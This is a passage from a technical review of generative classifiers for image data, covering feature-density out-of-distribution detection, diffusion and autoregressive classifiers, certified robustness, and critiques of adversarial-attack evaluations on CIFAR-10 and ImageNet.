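Another way to reduce class-irrelevant detail is to model a trained classifier's internal features instead of pixels. The classifier turns an image into a vector of these features, f(x), which its final layer uses to choose a class. Fitting a density to these vectors for each class gives a generative classifier over features. Deep Bayes on VGG16 features was one example. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler density that requires no retraining.

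They computed the mean μ_c of each class's feature vectors and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score of an image is minus its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. Up to scale and a constant, M(x) is the log-density of the features under the best-fitting class.

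The final layer of an ordinary classifier gives every class a score that is linear in the features. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to the same form of posterior, because the quadratic term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) is equal for all classes and cancels. The density keeps that term, so it is low when an image's features are far from every class. The matching posterior does not prove that the features are Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues found that a classifier that picks the nearest mean was about as accurate as the original network.

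Wrong labels can be easier to detect in a smaller feature space because the log-density varies less among members of a class. In 512 independent Gaussian dimensions, its standard deviation is about 16 nats, compared with 1,260 nats for the pixel model. If a wrong label lowers the log-density by 14 nats, a rough calculation gives an AUC for detecting the wrong label of about 0.73 in the feature space and 0.503 in the pixel model. Classes that lie further apart would give a higher AUC. This benefit requires measuring the distance to the mean of the supplied class, but M(x) uses the nearest class and so ignores the supplied label.

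Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One slightly alters each image to raise its score before measuring it, which tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The other combines scores from many layers of the network, because some differences can appear in early layers but not in the final features. The table gives results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data.

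| Score | SVHN images rejected when 5% of CIFAR-10 is rejected | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with altered input | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with all layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The refinements to the Mahalanobis score account for much of its success. ODIN, an earlier method that alters the input and adjusts the class probabilities, uses no density over features, yet it rejected 86.6% of the house numbers, well above the plain Mahalanobis score. In the bacteria results of Ren and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score was close to chance, possibly because newly discovered bacteria are scattered among the known groups on the family tree instead of forming a distant group.

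Lee and colleagues detected 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet while accepting 95% of normal images. A detector tuned on one simple attack also worked on more complex ones. However, as with the CIFAR-10 flow, success against the Carlini–Wagner attack is weak evidence that a detector will catch other attacks.

### Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity

Mukhoti and colleagues kept the idea of Gaussian features but gave the density only one job. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary classifier and afterwards fits a Gaussian to each class's features, with a separate mean and covariance per class. It then applies two scores in order:

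1. If the features have low density under all the Gaussians together, DDU rejects the input as unfamiliar.
2. If the density is high, it uses the entropy of the original classifier to decide whether the input is ambiguous.

A single Gaussian model is generally not the best at both describing the features and predicting the labels, because the best parameters for each task can differ. In a small artificial example with 4% wrong labels, the Gaussian model was completely certain about an ambiguous point. Flows have a similar conflict between accuracy and likelihood. DDU avoids this conflict by using two models on the same features, a Gaussian model to describe them and the classifier's own posterior to predict the labels.

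To test both scores together, Mukhoti and colleagues built Ambiguous-MNIST. They encoded two real digits with a variational autoencoder, mixed the codes and decoded the mixture, which gives a single shape between the two digits instead of one digit laid over the other. They drew several labels per image from the class probabilities of a group of existing classifiers, and discarded images on which the classifiers' predictions differed too much, since these were often junk. Ambiguous-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines them with equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits.

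They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST as unfamiliar data. The table shows the AUC for separating clothes from both clear and ambiguous digits.

| Network | Posterior entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 as modified for DDU | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did not separate clothes from ambiguous digits in any network. Feature density separated the two almost perfectly in the modified ResNet, but it did not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones, because their densities overlapped. Entropy did separate these, and it was highest for the most ambiguous digits.

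In a second experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly chose the five images that seemed most informative from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels when they chose images with low feature density. When they used high entropy instead, they kept selecting ambiguous digits, from which the network learned little, and accuracy peaked at about 50%.

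On photographs, feature density detects unfamiliar images much better than pixel likelihood does. With a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN with an AUC of 0.979 and CIFAR-100 with 0.913, against 0.07 and 0.51 for the class-conditional Glow. A fairer baseline is the entropy of an ordinary Wide-ResNet's predictions, which reached 0.944 and 0.894. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects chosen to be difficult, feature density with a ResNet-50 reached only 0.594, and entropy reached 0.507.

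The Ambiguous-MNIST results do not show that DDU would reject blended photographs. Those networks were trained on tens of thousands of ambiguous digits with conflicting labels, which directly taught them to split probability between classes. CIFAR-10 does not provide such training. DDU could still reject a double exposure for having unusual features, but the experiments do not test this. Neither DDU score uses a supplied label, so detecting a wrong label would again require the posterior of that label.

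### What the features leave out

A network that compresses 3,072 input values into a few hundred features has to give many different images the same feature vector. A density over features can't tell those images apart, so an unfamiliar object that shares its features with an ordinary cat gets the same density as the cat. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse, and it explains why the same Gaussian method worked so poorly with LeNet.

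DDU tries to limit the problem by controlling how the network changes distances. The aim is to find constants K_L and K_U such that, for any two inputs,

K_L × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ K_U × input distance.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help with the lower limit, which keeps different inputs apart. Spectral normalisation caps how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps with the upper limit and so stops small changes from having large effects. Residual connections seem to matter more, since removing spectral normalisation from the Wide-ResNet lowered the AUC on SVHN only from 0.979 to 0.961.

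A network with fewer features than pixels cannot strictly limit how much it shrinks the distances between images, so DDU can only encourage it to preserve distances for inputs that matter. The limit on how much the network can stretch distances is also too loose to protect against attacks. In the digit experiments, each layer could stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, so 18 layers could stretch them by a factor of more than a hundred million.

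An attacker can exploit this. Ordinary networks are vulnerable because small changes to the pixels can move their features from one class to another. If the attacker moves a cat's features into the middle of the dog cluster, the feature density is high and the entropy is low, so the image passes both of DDU's checks. Attacks in the re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues defeated deep Bayes on VGG16 features every time, which confirms that a density over features need not prevent such attacks.

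### Altering the model instead of the image

*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) measures how easily an error in the fitted distribution of these simpler generative classifiers could change a prediction. It defines a prediction's robustness as the smallest change to the distribution that makes another class at least as probable. This differs from robustness to adversarial perturbations because the input stays fixed.

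One way to alter a distribution q is to mix it with an arbitrary distribution q′:

(1 − δ) q + δ q′.

This can lower the probability of an observed value to (1 − δ)q or raise it to (1 − δ)q + δ. For naive Bayes, the method uses the lowest possible probabilities for the predicted class and the highest for a competing class, then finds the δ at which the prediction could change.

Unlike the posterior, the score responds to low likelihood as well as ambiguity. In an example with a single feature and two equally common classes, one value of the feature has probability 0.9 under class A and 0.1 under class B, and another has probabilities 0.009 and 0.001. Both values give A a posterior of 90%. If the class frequencies stay fixed, however, the prediction changes at δ = 0.44 for the first value and at δ = 0.008 for the second. The prediction for the rarer value is fragile because a small error in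 the model could outweigh all the evidence for A.

Detavernier and De Bock did test the method for rejection. They ranked predictions by robustness, rejected the least robust first and measured accuracy on the rest. The tests covered 11 small tabular datasets with discrete features, on subjects such as credit, medicine and student grades. They used naive Bayes and generative forests, which combine decision trees that each define a joint distribution over classes and features. In the forests, the method alters the branch weights. The table shows average accuracy on the remaining predictions, using whichever new measure of alteration did best overall for each model.

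| Model | Score | 10% rejected | 75% rejected | 90% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Robustness | 82.2% | 91.6% | 93.1% |
| Naive Bayes | Largest class probability | 82.2% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| Naive Bayes | Ensemble disagreement | 81.9% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Generative forest | Robustness | 84.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Generative forest | Largest class probability | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
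| Generative forest | Ensemble disagreement | 83.7% | 89.9% | 91.7% |

The scores differed little for naive Bayes. Robustness worked much better than class probability for generative forests at high rejection rates, where the forest's most confident predictions were not its most accurate. Ensemble disagreement did about as well as robustness or slightly better at those rates, but it required retraining the model on ten resampled datasets. Detavernier and De Bock describe the experiments as preliminary and do not name a best score.

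The experiments include no images, blends or adversarial inputs. The method would also be difficult to apply to a flow, because a flow's likelihood depends on millions of shared network weights. Naive Bayes and generative forests are easier because they consist of small distributions, and a simple formula gives the worst alteration of each.

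## Do diffusion and autoregressive classifiers overcome these limits?

Diffusion classifiers overcome some of these limits. They can combine high accuracy with good likelihoods, one of them gives blended photographs lower likelihoods than real ones, and some come with a guarantee against small attacks. But the main experiments on these models measure accuracy, so we know very little about whether they can reject the inputs they would misclassify.

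### Two ways to classify with a diffusion model

A diffusion model, also called a score-based model, learns to remove noise from images. During training, we add Gaussian noise ε, scaled by σ_t, to an image x to get x_t = x + σ_t ε, and the network learns to predict ε from x_t. The noise level t ranges from almost no noise to enough to erase the image. A class-conditional model also receives the label y. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

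Zimmermann and colleagues calculated exact likelihoods from such a model. Adding noise is a random process, but an ordinary differential equation without randomness turns the distribution of images into the same distribution of noise. It moves each image along a fixed path x(t) to an end point x(T), and the likelihood is

log p(x|y) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(x(t), t, y) dt.

Here p_T is the Gaussian noise distribution, f is the velocity along the path, and the divergence ∇·f measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. The equation applies a flow's change-of-variables formula in infinitely many tiny steps. Unlike the Jacobian term in a flow with one Gaussian per class, the divergence term depends on the label, so it also affects the classification.

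Other diffusion classifiers skip the differential equation and use the denoising error, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x|y) ≥ −(average over t and ε of w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²) + constant,

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise and w_t is a weight for each noise level. The classifier adds noise to the image, runs the network once with each label, and picks the label with the smallest average error. The idea is that knowing the image shows a frog makes it slightly easier to separate frog from noise.

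### Accurate classification and lower likelihood for blends

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single network for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They found that separate networks for each class, as in Analysis by Synthesis, trained unstably and overfitted, with only a tenth of the images for each to learn from. Their model classified 95.04% of test images correctly at 3.11 bits per dimension, compared with 84.0% at 3.53 for the most accurate flow of Fetaya and colleagues. The discriminative Wide-ResNet in the comparison reached 95.42%. A deeper version of their model improved the fit to 3.08 bits per dimension without changing the accuracy.

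The model was trained on likelihood alone, with no extra weight on the label. At 3.11 bits per dimension, an image takes about 9,550 bits to encode, and knowing the label can still save at most 3.3 of them. So the label's tiny share of the loss makes classes hard for some models to learn, but a better model can still learn them.

The interpolation test was repeated with the score-based model, and the likelihood was calculated at 24 points on the line between each of 500 pairs of images. On average, the likelihood dropped in the middle of the line, whereas the CIFAR-10 flow's likelihood had risen slightly there. The flow results on BG-MNIST had suggested that detail unrelated to the class is enough to hide the drop. But the score-based model gave blends a lower likelihood even on CIFAR-10's detailed photographs, so the outcome also depends on how well the model fits the data.

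The result also weakens Du and Mordatch's explanation that flows leave spurious density between clusters of images. Like a flow, the differential equation continuously transforms one connected distribution, yet it assigns lower likelihood to images that lie between photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation along the path but did not set a rejection threshold, so we can't tell from the lower average how many blends and how many real photographs a threshold would reject.

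### Attacks still succeed every time

Zimmermann and colleagues attacked the model with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classification loss while keeping it within a permitted distance of the original. They had to differentiate through the whole path, and a single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes, so they used only 216 images. They also checked the gradients against numerical estimates.

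Accuracy fell to 0% under attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5. Because none of the 216 images was classified correctly, the true accuracy under these attacks is very likely below 1.4%.

For comparison, their table lists an adversarially trained network with 82.32% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 66.56% under the L2 attack. These two numbers are probably swapped. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports results for two networks trained with the same recipe. The one trained against L∞ attacks kept 63.28% accuracy under them, and the one trained against L2 attacks kept 81.05% under them. The row may therefore also combine results from two networks. Neither possibility affects the score-based model's 0%.

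Accepting blends therefore cannot be the whole cause of adversarial weakness, since this model gives blends a lower likelihood and still misclassifies every attacked image. Zimmermann and colleagues go further and rule it out as an explanation for their model's lack of robustness. That is reasonable for classification errors, but Fetaya and colleagues had used blends to explain why an attack could both fool the classifier and pass the likelihood threshold. The attack on the score-based model did not have to pass a threshold, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not report the likelihoods of the attacked images, so we don't know whether those images would pass one. We can't infer this from the blends' likelihoods, because blends lie much further from real photographs than attacked images do.

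### Two proposed explanations

Zimmermann and colleagues asked why generative classifiers resist attacks on MNIST but not on photographs, and offered two possible reasons.

The first limit is how the models measure distance. Analysis by Synthesis relies on Euclidean distance, which works well for digits and makes its guarantee for each image possible. For photographs, Euclidean distance matches human perception poorly. For example, shifting a picture of a cat sideways by two pixels can change it more by this measure than an attack does, although people would still see the same picture. The score-based model also has no guarantee that its likelihoods behave sensibly, even very close to a training image.

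The second is the size of the latent space. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) that a generative classifier needs a low-dimensional latent space to be robust. Analysis by Synthesis describes each digit with a short code. The score-based model and flows both map each image to a point with as many dimensions as the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

The hypothesis fits all three kinds of model, but the models also differ in many other ways. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test either explanation by changing only the metric or only the latent dimension.

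### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues reported much better results with the denoising error. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier tries to repair the image before classifying it. The repair takes five gradient steps that lower the denoising error *without* a label, which raises a lower bound on log p(x). It can change each colour value by at most 8/255. Unlike the marginal rule, which uses p(x) to decide whether to reject an image, this method uses it to change the image into a more likely one.

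The evaluation used 512 CIFAR-10 images and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, adapted to the model. The table also includes versions without repair and versions that pass the repaired image to a discriminative network. "Random" repair uses one randomly chosen noise level at each step, and "full" repair uses all of them.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | L∞, limit 8/255 | L2, limit 0.5 |
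|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based model, exact likelihood | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier, no repair | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Full repair, then discriminative network | 95.0% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| Random repair, then discriminative network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Full repair, then diffusion classifier | 93.2% | 73.2% | 80.3% |
| Random repair, then diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
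| Adversarial training against L∞ attacks | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Adversarial training against L2 attacks | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% |

With a discriminative network, nearly all the robustness came from the randomness in the repair. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness smooths out small peaks that an attacker could exploit, but it may also just weaken the attack. With full repair, the diffusion classifier was still 73.2% accurate under the L∞ attack, so it seems to contribute some robustness that the discriminative network lacks.

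They defended the L∞ result with several checks, which vary in strength:

- The main attack treats the repair step as if it left the image unchanged, because exact gradients need too much memory. With exact gradients, they could attack only a version with a single repair step, whose accuracy was 69.5%, against 69.9% under the approximate attack. The five-step version never faced exact gradients.
- Gradients calculated repeatedly for the same image were very similar, so random noise in the gradients did not obviously mislead the attack.
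- They retrained a similar network with an ordinary classification loss instead of the denoising loss. It classified 82.5% of test images correctly, but the same attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%. This shows that the attacks can break such a network, and it suggests that learning to denoise matters for robustness.
- One attack tried to give the altered image the same class scores as a real image from another class, a technique for evading likelihood-based detectors. Accuracy under this attack was 90.0%, slightly *higher* than without any attack. An attack that has no effect says little about robustness.

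Chen and colleagues also calculated what an optimal diffusion classifier would do. For each class, it averages the differences between the input and that class's images, giving most weight to the closest ones, and picks the class with the shortest average difference. AutoAttack never fooled it, which they took as support for the idea that accurate density estimation leads to robustness. However, the "optimal" model had minimal error on the test images as well as the training images, so it had in effect memorised every test photograph with its label. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, an attacked photograph can be at most 1.74 from its original in L2, while two unrelated photographs are about 20 apart. Looking up the nearest stored image would therefore also classify the attacked photographs correctly, and the perfect score is little evidence of how the classifier would perform on new ones.

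Defences that repair images warrant caution. Using exact gradients and a better step size, Chen and colleagues themselves reduced the L∞ accuracy of DiffPure, an earlier method that removes attacks by adding noise and then denoising, from a published 71.3% to 44.5%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate evaluation which found that researchers working on this kind of purification had overestimated the robustness gains from diffusion models. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation when they classify an image, and the Robust Diffusion Classifier uses both. Its 75.7% may be correct, but it needs to be tested against stronger attacks before one can rely on it.

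Chen and colleagues did not add a detector, so their experiments do not show whether the remaining errors have low likelihood. They tried an attack that also aimed for a high p(x), to make the repair step less likely to change the image. Accuracy under this attack was 77.5%. The attack is close to a detector-aware one, but they measured only accuracy. A rejection rule for this model would also have to use the image's likelihood before repair, because the repair raises the likelihood of attacked images too.

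### What the certificates prove

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same group, proves a robustness guarantee that doesn't depend on whether a test attack was strong enough. Its first proof covers the unmodified diffusion classifier. The denoising error is an average over many noisy copies of the image. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps almost completely with the original distribution. The average therefore cannot change quickly, even if the network's output for a single copy can.

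The proof gives a constant L that limits how fast any class probability can change with L2 distance. If the correct class has probability p_A and the strongest competitor has p_B, no attack can change the answer within a distance of

(p_A − p_B) / 2L.

Even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, this is only 0.39 for their model, and the average over test images was 0.156.

They obtained larger guarantees with randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to an image thousands of times, classifies every noisy copy and takes a vote. If p_A and p_B are now shares of the vote, the guaranteed distance is

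(σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share to a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and votes of 99% and 1%, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. In practice, one estimates the votes from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Smoothing works with any classifier that can handle noisy images, but a classifier trained on clean images usually can't. Chen and colleagues therefore derived a lower bound on the likelihood of an image that is already noisy. Their best version first estimates the clean image without using a label, then adds more noise and checks which label makes the network produce the same estimate again.

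On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this classifier was 91.2% accurate without an attack. It was provably correct for 82.2% of the images under every L2 change up to 0.25, for 70.7% up to 0.5 and for 54.5% up to 0.75. A version with more noise was provably correct for 38.2% at a distance of 1.0. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the provably correct share was 46.3% at 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0.

These guarantees require an enormous amount of computation. The most accurate CIFAR-10 version used 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, which multiplies to 100 million network evaluations per image, although the paper gives the total as a billion. The paper also describes a way to reduce the computation by using the same noisy copy for every class. The denoising error varies so much between copies that comparing classes on different ones is unreliable. Using the same copy removes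 most of that variation, and about eight noise levels are then enough for good accuracy on clean images.

The certificates guarantee correct answers, not refusals. By Tramèr's theorem, a classifier robust on 70.7% of images at a distance of 0.5 could serve as a detector robust on the same share at 1.0, but the detector would be even slower. A cut-off on class probability is hard to interpret for the unsmoothed classifier because Chen and colleagues divide its total error by the number of input values and noise levels before calculating the probabilities. This division doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but it makes the probabilities more even than Bayes' rule would.

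### Is the conflict resolved?

The conflict is resolved for small L2 attacks because the exact-likelihood model and the smoothed diffusion classifier compute different scores. At a limit of 0.5, attacks fooled the exact-likelihood model on every image, while the diffusion classifier provably withstands all such attacks on 70.7% of images. The diffusion classifier's score is a denoising error averaged over noise around the image, and smoothing adds a further average. The exact likelihood is computed along a single path from the image and depends on the network's derivatives along that path, so neither proof applies to it.

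The networks, training objectives and attacks also differ, so the published results do not prove that averaging over noise explains the whole gap. Averaging is the most plausible explanation, because the first certificate assumes nothing about the network except that its outputs are bounded.

The conflict remains partly unresolved for L∞ attacks. The 8/255 limit allows larger L2 changes than any published certificate covers, so the claim of 75.7% accuracy at this limit depends entirely on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

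The certificates are also relevant to the two explanations that Zimmermann and colleagues offered. The certified classifiers have no low-dimensional latent code, so such a code cannot be necessary for robustness to small L2 changes. Their denoising error is a squared Euclidean distance, so using a metric that matches human perception poorly does not rule out robustness. The guarantees require a score that changes slowly when the pixels change slightly. Analysis by Synthesis also has this property, but the nested-shells counterexample showed in theory that a better density fit alone does not provide it.

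### Avoiding shortcuts

Modelling the whole image helps more clearly when the test data differ from the training data in ordinary ways. A discriminative network can learn a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with the label but does not define it. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair may partly rely on gender and fail on blond men. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* argues that once a shortcut explains most training examples, the classification loss does little to make the network learn anything else. A generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the input, so it continues to learn about the hair.

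The paper tested this with diffusion models on four image datasets and with a language model on a dataset of online comments. For each class, the language model replaces the usual start-of-text symbol with a symbol for that class and calculates how likely the comment is given that symbol. In the table, "shifted" accuracy is accuracy on the worst-performing group, on data from a new source such as a different hospital, or on both.

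| Dataset | Discriminative, ordinary data | Generative, ordinary data | Discriminative, shifted | Best anti-shortcut method, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
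| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers were the most accurate on shifted data in all five datasets, although their lead on CelebA was only half a percentage point, and on CivilComments they were more than ten points less accurate on ordinary data. The comparison is fair in that every model was trained from scratch and nobody used knowledge of the shift to choose settings, but the generative and discriminative models had different architectures.

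Zimmermann and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Their model classified 76.2% of them correctly, compared with 74.4% for a Wide-ResNet. When they excluded corruptions that add noise, which a denoising model should handle well, their model did worse than the Wide-ResNet (75.7% compared with 80.2%).

Classifying shifted data accurately can even conflict with rejecting unusual images. In Waterbirds, birds appear on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird, and the hard cases are the mismatches. A classifier scores well by naming the bird correctly in these images, but a likelihood threshold that worked perfectly might reject them because the combination is rare. The main comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether these models could detect which images they still misclassify.

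Accuracy under natural shifts also does not imply resistance to attacks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* makes this distinction, but it lists the work of Zimmermann and colleagues among studies that found improved adversarial robustness, although their model failed on every attacked image.

### A visual autoregressive classifier

Diffusion classifiers are slow, and they get slower as the number of classes grows. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a visual autoregressive model instead. The model converts an image into 680 discrete codes, or tokens, arranged in grids from coarse to fine. It then predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the label, so a single pass through the network gives the exact likelihood of the tokens for one class. The first five grids contain only 55 tokens, but they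 are usually enough to rule out most classes.

The basic version classified 83.3% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Chen, Inouye and Gao traced part of the problem to unstable likelihoods. When they added a little noise to an image's internal features, the decoded picture looked almost the same, but 69% of its tokens changed and the likelihood changed noticeably. Adding up the likelihoods of ten slightly noisy versions raised accuracy to 88.3%.

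They also fine-tuned the model to raise the likelihood of each training image under its correct label and lower it under a wrong one, relative to the original model. This directly addresses Fetaya and colleagues' finding that maximum likelihood makes too little use of the label. Fine-tuning alone gave 88.7%, and both changes together gave 89.7%.

A faster autoregressive version that combines these changes reached 89.3%, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier that needed 89 times as much computation. A discriminative ResNet-50 reached 91.9% with about a thousandth of the faster version's computation. The comparison also lists the ImageNet flow of Mackowiak and colleagues at 51.1%, which looks too low because they had reported 67.3% for the same label weight on the harder task with all 1,000 classes.

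The autoregressive model did worse than the diffusion classifier on unfamiliar styles. On sketches, the faster version of the autoregressive model scored 34.0%, against 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ResNets tend to get wrong, it scored 10.0%, better than ResNet-50's 2.0% but below the 14.4% to 21.7% of three discriminative transformers. Chen, Inouye and Gao infer that the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches comes from learning to denoise rather than from modelling p(x|y) itself. With only ten test images per class, small differences between models mean little, but the gap on sketches is large.

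Their method for explaining predictions shows where an image contains information about its class. For each token r, they calculate

log p(r | coarser grids, y) − log p(r | coarser grids).

Detail that is equally likely with or without the label contributes nothing, so a map of these differences highlights the parts of the image that matter for the class. In a photograph of a little blue heron, the highlighted regions support "heron" over "goose". The differences over the whole image add up to log p(x|y) − log p(x). We can use this log ratio to check a supplied label, but not to check whether the image is normal.

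The main experiments do not test rejection or adversarial attacks, but the unstable tokens are a reason for concern about both. If an invisible change can alter most of the tokens, it can also move the likelihood across a rejection threshold, and an attacker could choose that change instead of adding random noise.

### Diffusion features in other classifiers

Some recent work uses diffusion models without classifying by likelihood. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to an image, pass it through a diffusion model trained without labels and take the activations from one layer. They train a small classifier on these features and leave the diffusion model unchanged. This takes much less computation than adversarial training.

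On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had 73% accuracy without an attack and 56% under AutoAttack, while an ordinary vision transformer fell from 97.9% to 0%. But the same classifier scored only 44% under APGD, one of the attacks that AutoAttack normally includes, and 39% under a simpler gradient attack. A collection of attacks should lower accuracy at least as much as any attack in it, so the 56% must overstate the classifier's robustness. A likely reason is that the added noise makes the gradients random.

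Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested this approach with attacks that average the gradient over the noise, and report that its robust accuracy drops substantially. In their own experiments, they fixed the noise so that it could not interfere with the attack. A simple classifier on diffusion features then withstood small changes better than an ordinary network, but was not competitive with adversarially trained networks.

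They therefore used the diffusion model only as a guide during adversarial training. For each training image, the classifier sees an attacked version and the diffusion model sees a version with ordinary noise. The training objective is

adversarial training loss − λ × similarity between the two sets of features,

so the classifier learns to give attacked images features like those of the diffusion model. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy with and without attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on top of the gains from training on images that a diffusion model generated. The finished classifier does not need the diffusion model, so it runs as fast as any other network of its size.

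Both methods produce discriminative classifiers. They benefit from what a diffusion model learns about images, but they do not calculate p(x|y) or p(x), so they have no likelihood to compare with a threshold. Yagoda and colleagues did not test any other way of rejecting inputs, and Huang and colleagues mainly measure accuracy under AutoAttack, which a classifier cannot improve by rejecting inputs.
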